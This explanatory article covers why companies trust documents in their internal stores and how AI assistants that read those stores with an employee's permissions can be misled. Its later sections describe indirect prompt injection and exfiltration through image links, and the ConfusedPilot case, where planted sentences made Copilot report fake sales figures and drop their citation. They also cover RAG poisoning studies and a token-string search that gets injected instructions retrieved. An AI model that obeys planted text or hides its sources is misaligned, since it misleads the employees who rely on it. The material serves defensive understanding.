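# Why companies trust their internal documents, and what happens when AI systems read them

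## Why internal repositories are treated as safe

Most organisations keep their working documents in a few internal repositories that require a login, such as a file store like Microsoft's SharePoint or Google Drive, staff mailboxes, a customer database and a ticket system for support requests. People who use these repositories tend to treat what they find there as safe because strangers cannot log in. This habit is trust by location, which means treating content as safe because of where it is stored, regardless of who wrote it.

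Internal repositories also hold a good deal of material from outside the company. Vendors send contracts and invoices, customers write complaints, applicants send CVs, and staff save them. This material did limited harm when only people read it, because someone who opens a vendor's PDF generally knows it came from the vendor. Companies have now connected these repositories to AI assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini, which search them with the access rights of the employee who asks. Researchers have shown that text planted by an outsider can change what such an assistant says or does.

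### The wall around the network

Companies treated their internal repositories as safe before AI systems began reading them. In the 1980s companies moved from single large shared computers to networks of many smaller ones, and then began connecting those networks to the internet. In 1983 a group of high-school students, later known as the Milwaukee 414s, got into US Department of Defense networks. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, slowed down the entire internet. Companies responded with the firewall, a device that lets only certain kinds of traffic pass between their own network and everyone else's. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace how this arrangement shaped people's thinking. Because a firewall protects a space, people came to treat everything inside it as equally trustworthy.

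Engineers had doubts from the start. Bill Cheswick, who built the gateway between AT&T's private network and the early internet, described his own work in 1990 as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". At a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, participants worried that firewalls encourage a false sense of security and slack practice behind them. They also understood that companies bought firewalls because guarding one gateway was less work than properly configuring many separate machines.

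By 2003 the corporate network perimeter had too many holes. That year the security chiefs of several large corporations, including Royal Mail, BP and Standard Chartered, founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against reliance on the perimeter, an approach they called de-perimeterisation. One founder, Paul Simmonds, compared the corporate border to a sieve that keeps out the lumps. He told Spencer and Pizio that AstraZeneca, where he had run security, had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and some 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. The Forum closed in 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced on its behalf that the industry had accepted the idea and the job was done.

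The Forum's favourite analogy was the ink canister in cash machines and armoured vans. If a thief breaks in, the ink stains the banknotes and makes them worthless. The lesson was that the wall matters less if the valuable thing itself is protected. But the analogy is about theft, and ink does nothing to stop a customer from paying in forged notes.

Google applied the same thinking in a programme called BeyondCorp. Ward and Beyer (2014) objected in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who breaches the perimeter gets fairly easy access to a "privileged intranet". They reported that Google was moving its corporate applications onto the open internet, so that being in the building would no longer give users any advantage. Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* describes the change as a shift of access controls from the network perimeter to individual users.

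John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the wider approach "zero trust". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later described it officially in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). *Zero Trust Architecture* uses the term "implicit trust zone" for the area behind a checkpoint, where everyone is trusted at least to the level the checkpoint granted. In its airport example, passengers, crew and staff pass through security, and everyone near the gates is then considered trusted. Zero trust shrinks this zone by moving checkpoints closer to each resource. An employee who has already logged in must still satisfy a policy, on an acceptable device, before using each further system.

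These changes took trust away from networks and devices but did not address the content of documents. The seven tenets that Rose and colleagues list require a company to treat every data source as a resource, secure all communication wherever it originates, grant access session by session, adjust that access by policy, monitor the state of its devices, authenticate strictly, and collect information to improve these measures. The tenets cover integrity only in the sense that messages have not been altered in transit and devices have not been compromised. An authorized employee can therefore open a supplier's misleading PDF on a healthy laptop over an encrypted connection without violating any of them.

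Rose and colleagues also limit the tenets to work inside an organisation or with its partners. They exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes because a company cannot impose its internal policies on customers. Complaints, web enquiries and many support requests arrive through those processes. These limits are reasonable for a framework that NIST designed to prevent data breaches and to stop intruders moving from machine to machine. NIST's 2025 practice guide, prepared with 24 collaborators, keeps the same aim of "secure authorized access" to resources.

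### Who may read, and who may have written

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who may read something, from integrity, which concerns who may have written or changed it. In Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of slides for a course on access control, a lecturer explains that a person must read a secret before leaking it but can introduce bad information without reading anything. For example, a customer who fills in a complaint form adds to a company's files without being able to open any of them.

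The controls in a document store mostly protect confidentiality. Permissions determine who can open a folder, sensitivity labels mark files as confidential or public, and data-loss-prevention rules stop labelled content from going where it should not. When Microsoft described its defences against manipulated AI assistants in July 2025, it recommended labels and data-loss-prevention rules to limit which files Copilot draws on. These controls reduce what an assistant can give away, but they don't show whether the text in a file is honest.

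Permissions give a store some control over integrity by limiting who can change the stored copy, but they don't establish where its content came from. If a purchasing clerk saves a supplier's brochure to the team folder, the system correctly records that the clerk put it there, and from then on the brochure carries a colleague's name. Ordinary office software rarely records a file's origin, though Windows does mark files that arrive from the internet.

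Microsoft and Google both scan the files people upload. Microsoft runs a common virus detection engine on files uploaded to SharePoint Online, OneDrive (its personal file store) and Teams (its chat program), but warns customers that the engine is not meant to be their only defence against malware. Organisations with Defender for Office 365 can add Safe Attachments, which opens files in a virtual environment to see what happens. Google scans Drive files for phishing and malware, but only up to 100 MB, and it cannot scan some file types. These scans look for files that attack a computer or lead the reader to a fake login page, so they would not catch a wrong bank account number in a contract.

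More recently the vendors have added checks aimed at AI. When a user asks Gemini to summarise emails or draw on files, Google first checks the content for malicious prompts and leaves out any item that fails. Microsoft offers a classifier called Prompt Shields for the same purpose and describes it as probabilistic, meaning that some attacks will get past it. Google's check runs when the assistant reads a file, so until then the file is treated like any other in the store. Both companies screen for hostile instructions, so these checks are not designed to catch a false statement in plain business prose.

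### Biba's rule, and why offices break it

Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, set out a strict answer to the integrity problem for the US Air Force in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The military models of the time protected secrets by letting users read only material at or below their clearance and write only at or above it, so that information could not leak to lower levels. Biba saw that this could not protect a document's correctness, because one secrecy level cannot set separate limits on who may read a document and who may change it. He gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes, which almost everyone should be able to read but almost nobody should be able to change, since a wartime logistics program may depend on it.

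So Biba gave every subject (a user, or a program running for one) and every object (a file, say) a second rating, an integrity level, written *il*. In the strictest of his policies, a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if

il(s) ≤ il(o),

and may modify it only if

il(o) ≤ il(s).

The surprising rule is the one for reading, which lets a subject read an object only if the object's integrity is at least as high as its own. Biba compared a direct threat to integrity to an assault with a knife, and an indirect one to poison in a meal. To guard against indirect threats, he wrote, the system must be able to identify, at each access, the ultimate source of the information and the path it travelled. That information is lost when the clerk saves the brochure to a SharePoint folder.

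An office that obeyed the rule would seize up within the hour. Give the public level 0, ordinary staff level 1 and the accounts department level 2. An accounts clerk at level 2 could not open a supplier's invoice, which comes from level 0. Biba also described a gentler version, the low-water mark policy, which lets the clerk read anything but lowers the clerk's level to match:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

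After reading one invoice, the clerk drops to level 0 and can no longer write to the ledger at level 2. Biba conceded that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A subject can cut off its own access to objects it needs, and the only way to recover is to restart it. In another variant, a file's level also falls whenever a contaminated subject writes to it. Careless behavior would eventually lower every file and user to the lowest level present, and bad changes would still go through, though they would be apparent.

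Offices do the reverse of what the rule demands as part of their normal work. Accounts departments turn outside invoices into payments, and recruiters turn strangers' CVs into interviews. This is tolerable because the person handling each document knows, or can find out, where it came from and discounts it accordingly. No software enforces that step. Recent work on origin labels for AI systems has revived Biba's levels. These labels are machine-readable marks that stay with a piece of text and record who wrote it or how far to trust it.

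### How outside material gets in

Outsiders have many ordinary ways of adding text to a company's stores, and none of them involves breaking in.

| Route | Who wrote the text | What it looks like once inside |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | A message among colleagues' messages |
| Shared file | A supplier, a client or a stranger on the same service | An entry in the employee's list of shared files |
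| Guest account | A contractor or partner | A document in the team's own folder |
| Web form | Any visitor to the website | A row in the customer database |
| Support ticket | A customer | A case record that staff add notes to |
| Job application | The applicant | An attachment in the recruiting system |
| Upload by an employee | Whoever sent it to the employee | A file under the employee's name |

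Some of these leave a visible trace of their origin. An outside email shows an outside address, and many companies add a banner to it. The trace can also mislead. Google's *Help prevent Drive spam and phishing* warns administrators that scammers share Drive documents containing harmful links, and that Drive then sends the victim a genuine automatic notice from Google. It suggests limiting outside sharing to an allowlist of trusted domains. Uploads by employees are harder to deal with because the person bringing in the text is trusted, authorized to do so, and usually has a good reason. An allowlist of sharing domains would not affect these uploads.

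### How far people trust a message from inside

A large study of email gives a partial answer. In lateral phishing, an attacker takes over a real employee's account and sends fraudulent messages from it, so they come from a genuine internal address. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019), a study done with the security company Barracuda Networks, covers 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. It found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. The researchers chose 23 of the organisations because of known incidents and drew the other 69 at random. Ten of those 69, or about 14%, had at least one incident in the seven months.

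Attackers relied on two stories, a problem with the recipient's account and a new or shared document. The word "document" occurred in 89 of the 180 incidents. Although the attackers had a whole mailbox of real correspondence to imitate, only 7% of incidents used content specific to the organisation or the recipient.

The researchers could see emails but not stolen passwords, so success was harder to measure. They counted an attack as successful only when an employee received a phishing email from a colleague's account and the employee's own account then sent related phishing emails, in most cases within two days. By this measure, 17 of the 154 attackers (11%) took over at least one more account, for a total of 23 accounts. The median successful attacker gained one account for every 542 colleagues emailed, and the most effective gained one for every 26. Ho and colleagues consider these figures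 underestimates, because they would miss an attacker who stole a password without using the account to send more phishing emails.

So employees were not especially gullible about any one message. Recipients wrote back to 107 of the attackers, some to ask whether the email was genuine, and 27 attackers replied with reassurances. The method works because one hijacked account can reach hundreds of people. The study by Ho and colleagues cannot show how much the internal address helped, since it did not compare the same lures sent from outside addresses. It also covers only messages that ask the reader to do something. An employee who opens a file in the team folder has no sender to suspect and may well be less wary, but the study has no data on that.

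### An assistant with the employee's permissions

AI assistants usually read a company's documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Details vary by product, but the steps are roughly these.

1. Software splits the documents into passages in advance. For each passage it computes a list of numbers that represents the subject matter, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
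2. An employee types a question. The system computes numbers for the question too, and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The system drops any passage that the employee has no permission to open.
4. It joins the remaining passages, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the employee's question into a single text, and feeds that text to the language model.
5. The model writes an answer. If it is an agent, meaning that it can take actions as well as answer, it may also search again, send an email or edit a file.

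The only security check is in step 3, and it protects confidentiality by confirming that the employee may read the passage. The check does not depend on who wrote the passage, so a paragraph from a customer's ticket and one from the finance director's memo are passed to the model in the same way if they match the question equally well.

Step 4 makes this dangerous. Language models take instructions in ordinary language, and at that point they receive everything as one run of words. If a retrieved passage contains something phrased as an instruction, the model may carry it out. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read while working for someone else. (Microsoft also calls this XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack.) The attacker never needs to talk to the assistant. As Microsoft explains, the instructions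 can be hidden in white text on a white background, but a plain text file also works.

The two main consequences are unintended actions, such as an assistant emailing a malicious link to the user's colleagues, and exfiltration, which means sending data out of the organisation to someone who should not have it. In one simple route that Microsoft describes, the injected text makes the model find private data and produce an image link that points to the attacker's server, with the data written into the address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to that server. This is a zero-click attack, because the victim does nothing beyond using the assistant as usual.

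Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023 and demonstrated it against several real products. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues build on that work in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), listing product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages as places where attackers can plant instructions. They add that models often trust retrieved text because it arrives through the system's own retrieval path, much as companies trust documents because of where they are stored. In their tests on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time before the researchers added their defences. That figure is a poor guide to how a 2026 assistant would behave, because it combines indirect attacks with attacks typed straight into the chat, and all three models are now well behind current ones.

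The underlying fault is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an example from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no access to that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote debugging output over the billing records.

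Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the company and some from the user, and could not keep the two apart when it opened a file. An AI assistant is in much the same position, because it holds the employee's authority to read and send but takes direction from whatever text its search returns. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it, so that users could only hand over files they were allowed to write to. This worked because the compiler received the file name separately from its other input. The remedy does not carry over directly to AI assistants, because a retrieved passage has no separate place in the model's input.

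Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Something similar happened to document stores. A folder of suppliers' brochures was reasonable to keep in 2020, and it later became a way to give instructions to software, even if nobody had changed a word in it.

### The case for trusting internal content

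Companies have a reasonable argument for trusting documents because of where they are stored. Anyone can publish a web page, but only employees, guests and a limited set of correspondents can put something into a company's SharePoint, so the share of malicious material there is bound to be far lower. The argument holds for a curated folder of policies that three people can edit, but it is much weaker for a mailbox or a ticket system, whose purpose is to accept text from anybody.

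Insiders are also accountable. They have contracts and managers, their actions are logged, and an employee who planted a false document would risk their career. Biba relied on a similar idea when he argued that rating a person's trustworthiness separately for disclosure and for sabotage is not very practical, since someone who can keep a secret is unlikely to corrupt a file. But the person held accountable is the one who uploaded the file, who may not have written it. The supplier who wrote the brochure has no agreement with the IT department, and the clerk who saved it did nothing wrong.

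Probably the strongest reason is that checking internal material takes too much work. Ho and colleagues note that many organisations handle tens of thousands of employee-sent emails a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of them would raise thousands of false alarms daily. They regarded even error rates of 1 to 10% as unworkable, and got their own detector below four false alarms per million emails only by concentrating on one kind of attack with telltale features, such as a link sent to many recipients. Misleading prose has no such features, so someone who knows the subject would have to read every document, and a company that did this would get little else done. Companies chose firewalls in the 1990s for a similar reason.

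Finally, the known losses from misleading text in companies' own files are small. Ho and colleagues cite an FBI estimate of $12.5 billion in losses from 78,617 reported email fraud incidents between October 2013 and May 2018, but in those cases someone eventually noticed that money was missing. Misleading internal text has no comparable record of damage. That may be because it rarely happens, but a planted paragraph that skewed a summary or a purchasing decision would also look like an ordinary mistake to anyone who found it later, so the company would not report it to the FBI.

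## How Windows marks files from the internet

For more than twenty years, Windows has recorded which files came from the internet. When a browser or mail program saves such a file, it attaches a hidden note called the Mark of the Web, which Office checks to determine how cautiously to open the file. The mark is the closest thing ordinary office software has to an origin label. It works fairly well on one person's computer, but a file that passes through SharePoint often loses it.

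### A number stored beside the file

The mark depends on NTFS, the standard Windows file system, which lets a file carry extra streams of data beside its main contents. A marked file has a stream named Zone.Identifier. Microsoft's specification gives it as plain text in this form:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

The number stands for a security zone. Internet Explorer, Microsoft's old browser, sorted addresses into five zones by how much the computer should trust them, and Windows still uses the same five.

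| ZoneId | Zone | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local machine | Files on the computer itself |
| 1 | Local intranet | Sites and file servers on the company's own network |
| 2 | Trusted sites | Addresses that a user or administrator has listed as safe |
| 3 | Internet | Everything else |
| 4 | Restricted sites | Addresses that someone has listed as unsafe |

Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, describes the mechanism in a post on his blog, text/plain (2016, updated until 2024). The mark originally held only the zone number, mostly for privacy. Web addresses can contain secrets, and attackers had already used Google to find saved web pages whose stored addresses included usernames and passwords. Microsoft later decided that storing the address a file came from was worth the risk, and Windows has done so since Windows 10.

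To find a file's zone, a program should ask Windows, which considers both the file's location and any mark on it. Lawrence gives the rules for conflicts between the two in text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022). Windows must treat a file marked 3 as an internet file even if it is on a trusted file server, and a mark of 0 cannot make a file on a remote server local. Windows uses the less trusted zone in both cases, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy, so here it does put a file's origin ahead of its location.

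### What Office does with the mark

According to Microsoft's *What is Protected View?*, Word, Excel and PowerPoint open files from the internet in Protected View, a read-only mode with most editing functions turned off. The file runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that blocks many kinds of malicious content. Clicking Enable Editing ends Protected View and makes the file a trusted document.

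Office treats macros more strictly. Macros are small programs inside a document, and criminals have long used them to install malware. Until 2022 Office switched off macros in a marked file but showed a banner with an Enable Content button, so an attacker only had to persuade the victim to click once. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a new banner without that button. A user who wants the macros must now open the file's Properties window and tick Unblock, which deletes the mark.

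Microsoft began rolling out the macro block with a preview on April 12, 2022. It paused the rollout in July and resumed it on July 27, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022). The slowest update channel got the change in January 2023. The block applies only to Office on Windows, not on Macs, phones or the web.

When someone opens a marked file that contains macros, Office makes these checks in order:

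1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, the macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this file's content before the change, the macros run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

### Where location still decides

A Trusted Location is a folder that a user or administrator has listed in Office's settings. Office ignores the mark on anything saved there, so a stranger's workbook runs its macros if someone moves it into the folder and opens it. Microsoft advises companies to use these folders sparingly.

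Administrators can also list a web address or file server as a trusted site, or put it in the intranet zone. Office then stops blocking macros in unmarked files that people open from it. Whether a site falls in the intranet zone can depend on details that have little to do with safety. A Windows option puts any site that bypasses the company's web proxy in the zone, and Lawrence warns that a proxy script can bring in ordinary internet sites this way. Office may also allow macros from a file server when the user opens it by name but block them when the user opens the same server by its numerical address.

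Microsoft has carried the same exceptions into newer protections. In 2024 researchers documented GrimResource, an attack that used .msc files, which open in a Windows administration tool, to run any code once the victim accepted a routine security prompt. Microsoft's fix blocks the tool from opening .msc files from the internet. The tool still opens them from the intranet and trusted zones, because some administrators keep .msc files on an internal server (Lawrence, *Mark-of-the-Web*, text/plain, 2024). In October 2025 File Explorer stopped previewing marked files, because Microsoft (2025) had found that a preview could leak a user's hashed password to an outside server. That block also does not apply to file servers in the intranet and trusted zones (*Windows Shell Previews*, text/plain, 2025).

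These exceptions exist because many companies run everyday processes on macros stored on their own servers, and a block without exceptions would stop those processes. Microsoft tells administrators who use the exceptions, "Be sure you control who is allowed to save files to these locations."

### A vendor's spreadsheet on a team site

Suppose a vendor emails a purchasing clerk a price list as an Excel workbook with macros. While the workbook is still an attachment, the clerk can see the vendor's outside address at the top of the message. There is no separate file on the clerk's disk to mark yet.

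When the clerk saves the attachment to a laptop, Outlook writes the mark, as SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, noted in 2025. The copy carries a 3, so Excel opens it in Protected View and blocks the macros. The method of saving can matter, though. When Lawrence tested Outlook 2010, it marked attachments that he opened or saved from the menu but not ones that he dragged to a folder. Current versions may behave differently.

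Next the clerk uploads the workbook to the purchasing team's SharePoint site. The upload sends the file's contents but leaves the Zone.Identifier stream on the laptop, so the copy that everyone else will use no longer has the vendor's mark. If the clerk had copied the workbook to a shared drive on an NTFS server, the mark would have been copied too, and Windows would have kept treating the workbook as an internet file.

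A colleague then opens the workbook from the team site. Microsoft's documentation gives a different result for each way of doing so.

| How the colleague opens it | Mark on the colleague's copy |
|---|---|
| "Open in Desktop App" on the SharePoint site or in a Teams channel | None |
| From a folder that the OneDrive program syncs to the computer | None |
| Download in a browser, with SharePoint in the internet zone | A new mark, ZoneId=3 |
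| Download in a browser, with SharePoint listed as a trusted site | A new mark, ZoneId=2, which does not trigger the block |

The last row combines the administrators' guide with a reply on Microsoft's community site. In the reply, Microsoft explained that files from trusted sites get a mark but Office does not block their macros by default.

So on the two most convenient routes, the colleague gets an unmarked workbook. Office disables its macros by default but shows the Enable Content button, which lets the colleague run them with one click. Microsoft removed that one-click option for internet files in 2022.

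The mark on the browser download records only that the file came from a SharePoint address, so the download is less safe than it looks. A budget that the finance director wrote that morning would get the same zone number, 3. A colleague who has to keep unblocking spreadsheets from the team site will learn to do it without thinking, even when the spreadsheet is the vendor's.

This is all deliberate. Microsoft recommends "Open in Desktop App" to departments whose macros have stopped working, and offers the trusted-site listing as another remedy. In its guide, Microsoft warns that anyone with permission to add files to SharePoint could add one with macros.

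As a partial safeguard for Microsoft 365 users, Office can open a file from another person's OneDrive in Protected View and ask whether the user trusts that person. If the user clicks "Trust Documents From This Person", every later file from that OneDrive opens normally. So once a colleague trusts the clerk, vendor files stored in the clerk's OneDrive also open normally.

### How attackers got rid of the mark

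Criminals found other ways to avoid the mark. One was to put the document in a container file, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO image (a single file that Windows can open as if it were a disc). The browser marked the container, but in 2022 the document inside often had no mark. Windows had no record that the document came from the internet, so the victim saw the old Enable Content button.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) covers attacks that the email security company's researchers had analysed by hand. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of macro attachments fell by about 66%. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns using VBA, the main macro language, fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June. Over the same months, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. The use of ISO files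 rose by more than 150%, and the number of campaigns using shortcut files rose by 1,675%.

These counts come from one company and depend heavily on a few large criminal groups. Macro use in Excel jumped in March 2022, for example, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was sending more mail. The block itself also seems an unlikely cause of the fall, because Microsoft did not bring it to the main version of Office until July 27, after the period that Proofpoint measured. Attackers seem to have responded to Microsoft's announcements, which came in October 2021 for an older type of Excel macro and in February 2022 for VBA.

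Microsoft closed the ISO gap in November 2022 by making files inside a disc image inherit the image's mark. Prominent criminal groups then used ISO files less, according to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023). By 2023 macros had almost disappeared from attacks, according to Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023). Attackers were trying PDFs, scripts hidden in web page attachments, and Microsoft OneNote files, which appeared in more than 120 campaigns within a few months.

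The mark therefore reduced one kind of attack, though attackers found others. It still depends on every program that handles a file. The archive program 7-Zip could not pass the mark to extracted files until version 22.0, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *7-Zip & MoW* notes that users must turn this feature on. In February 2024 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its own handling of internet shortcut files. The code checked for the hidden stream directly instead of getting the file's zone from Windows, so it missed unmarked shortcuts on an attacker's server.

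Attackers were still finding such flaws in 2026. In February Microsoft patched three flaws that attackers were already using to get past security checks. They were in the Windows Shell (the desktop and file windows), an old web page component and Word. The security company Rapid7 (2026) judged that each probably involved tricking Windows into dropping the mark. In October Microsoft fixed another flaw under attack, which let a crafted file skip the warnings and Protected View once the victim opened it. A researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026) counted it as the third exploited Windows Shell flaw of the year. One of the earlier two Shell flaws has links to the hacking group APT28, and the other arose because Microsoft's first patch was incomplete. In November Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws, and attackers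 were already exploiting only one of them, a spoofing bug in Outlook, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### Why the mark does not help an AI reader

Microsoft built the mark to stop a file from harming the computer that opens it. Office uses it to block macros, and File Explorer uses it to prevent password leaks. Microsoft designed Protected View to leave the text readable, because reading a Word document was not supposed to be dangerous. An instruction planted in a customer's complaint for an AI system to read contains no code for Office to block.

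The mark also belongs to a file on an NTFS disk, whereas an assistant searches an index of extracted passages. The vendor's workbook had lost its mark before it reached that index. Even if software indexed the clerk's marked copy, it would copy the text but not the stream that holds the mark, unless a developer had written code to store the zone with each passage. An employee who pastes a vendor's paragraph into a new memo also creates a file with no mark, and so can an AI system that drafts the memo.

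A developer could write that code, but the zone number would be of limited use to an assistant. It records how a file reached one computer, so a file marked 3 could have come from a vendor, a newspaper or, if someone downloaded it from SharePoint in a browser, the finance director.

Blocking text is also a much harder choice than blocking programs. Lawrence could recommend refusing every .msc file from the internet because practically all legitimate ones come with Windows, so the rule rarely blocks a file that users need. An assistant that refused all outside text would stop office work, as Biba's strict policy would.

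## Experiments on planting one document among thousands

A vendor's paragraph in a SharePoint folder affects an AI assistant's answer only if the assistant's search retrieves it. A company with half a million files might expect the search to miss one bad document. Since 2024, researchers have planted documents in large collections to test whether the search retrieves them and whether they change the model's answer. These attacks are demonstrations on test data, with no real victims.

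### How a search picks passages

Engineers call the passages that a RAG system searches "chunks". A chunk has a clearer subject than a whole forty-page report and takes up less of the model's input. For example, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, cut web pages into chunks of 256, 512 or 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each chunk overlapped the previous one by 128 tokens so that a sentence on a boundary would stay whole in at least one of them.

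An embedding model computes the list of numbers that represents each chunk. This list, the chunk's embedding, often runs to 768 or more numbers. The software then scores each chunk against the question's embedding, usually by cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's embedding and d the chunk's. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In the last step, top-k selection, the software passes the k highest-scoring chunks to the language model. Researchers usually set k between 3 and 10.

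Suppose a store holds 100,000 chunks, k is 3, and each embedding has only two numbers. A purchasing clerk has saved a note from a supplier, Harlow, that falsely states the company must pay within seven days. An employee asks how soon the company has to pay Harlow, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

| Chunk | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow's false note | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.99 |
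| Payment clause in the contract | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Purchasing guide | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Minutes of a finance meeting | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |
| Canteen menu | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |

All the lists have a length of about 1, so the score is the sum of the products. For the note it is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.99. If the other 99,995 chunks score below 0.80, the model receives the note, the contract clause and the guide. The note is then a third of what the model reads, although it makes up only 0.001% of the store. Adding a million canteen menus to the store would not change any of these scores. The note only has to beat the third-best genuine chunk, which scores 0.80, so it would be left out only if at least three genuine chunks scored above 0.99.

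### Five planted texts, then one

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, ran the first systematic test of this kind of attack. They used three public question sets, with databases of about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. From each set they drew 100 questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five short texts per question. In the harder version, the attacker could not see the database or use the search software or the language model.

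Each planted text combined a copy of the question, which made it a close match in a search, with a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the wrong answer as fact. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

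These figures are weak evidence about the effect of a single stray document. The researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the model received almost nothing else. When they raised k, the number of texts retrieved, above five, the model received more genuine passages and the success rate fell. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test does not show how a system weighs conflicting evidence.

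Korn therefore planted one document per question among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and had the search return ten passages. GPT-5-mini answered 921 questions, chosen because the search already found a correct passage for each. Each planted document gave a wrong answer and said that many older sources were wrong. A standard RAG system adopted the wrong answer on 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The rate was 24.4% for a system in which the model writes small programs to inspect and compare all the passages on a topic. Without the planted documents, both systems answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

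Korn also planted false passages that did not mention other sources. These did less damage than the passages that discredited older sources, and in three of the four designs most of the difference arose after retrieval. So the discrediting remark mattered more than any tuning for the search.

### A fake sales report in SharePoint

A similar remark decided the outcome in a test on a commercial product. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), from the University of Texas at Austin and Symmetry Systems, tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 on files in SharePoint. The title of their paper, *ConfusedPilot*, refers to Hardy's confused deputy. In their scenario, a saleswoman named Eve wants her company to pull out of a region, so she shares a fake sales report showing losses there, although her manager's genuine report shows growth.

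The fake report did not work on its own. When an executive asked about sales, Copilot summarised both reports and linked to each, so the conflict was visible. Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all other documents, and Copilot gave only the fake figures, wherever in the report she put the sentence. When she added another sentence asking for no citation for privacy reasons, Copilot also dropped the link to her report. When she marked the report confidential, Copilot refused to answer questions on the subject, even though the genuine report was still there.

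Copilot searched an index that it updated at intervals, so changes took effect late. With one fake among 100 genuine documents on the subject, the answers changed after 74 seconds. With five among 500, they changed after 336 seconds. Copilot kept using the fake report for about 42 seconds after Eve deleted it, and cited it with a dead link. In a related test, the contents of confidential documents still appeared in answers for nearly three minutes after deletion.

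A few minutes matter little by themselves, but copies of the false figures can last longer. If the executive saves Copilot's answer in a memo, the figures stay in the store after Eve deletes her report. Copilot can then retrieve the memo, which carries the executive's name, for the next person who asks.

The researchers tested an attack by an employee, Eve, on a 2024 version of Copilot, with test documents they generated from a public question set. They did not test an attack by an outsider whose file a clerk saves to a shared folder, though that outsider would be in much the same position as Eve.

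### Getting an unrelated instruction retrieved

Eve's report was about the subject of the executive's question, so the search was likely to find it. An instruction to email a file to a stranger is unrelated to anything an employee would ask, so a search is unlikely to return it. Many early demonstrations of indirect prompt injection avoided this problem by placing the instruction in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked whether an ordinary question would ever retrieve such text.

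They used 11 public collections, including scientific abstracts, financial questions and Wikipedia, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection they took 100 questions, planted one text per question, and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. An instruction planted on its own never appeared there. Putting a copy of the question in front of it, as Zou and colleagues had done, helped only somewhat. On a collection of debate arguments, the text was retrieved about 20% of the time with this method.

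So Chang and colleagues put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction, and had software choose the string to raise the score. If E is the embedding model, q the question, d the instruction and x the string, the software looks for the x that makes

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x + d))

as large as possible, where x + d means the string followed by the instruction. The attacker needs no access to the company's files or to the inner workings of the embedding model, only the ability to send it text and get embeddings back. The search for a string goes like this:

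1. Draw 5,000 random strings of ten tokens each.
2. Score each string in front of the instruction.
3. Take the best-scoring fifth, and make the tokens that appear in them more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds and use the best string.

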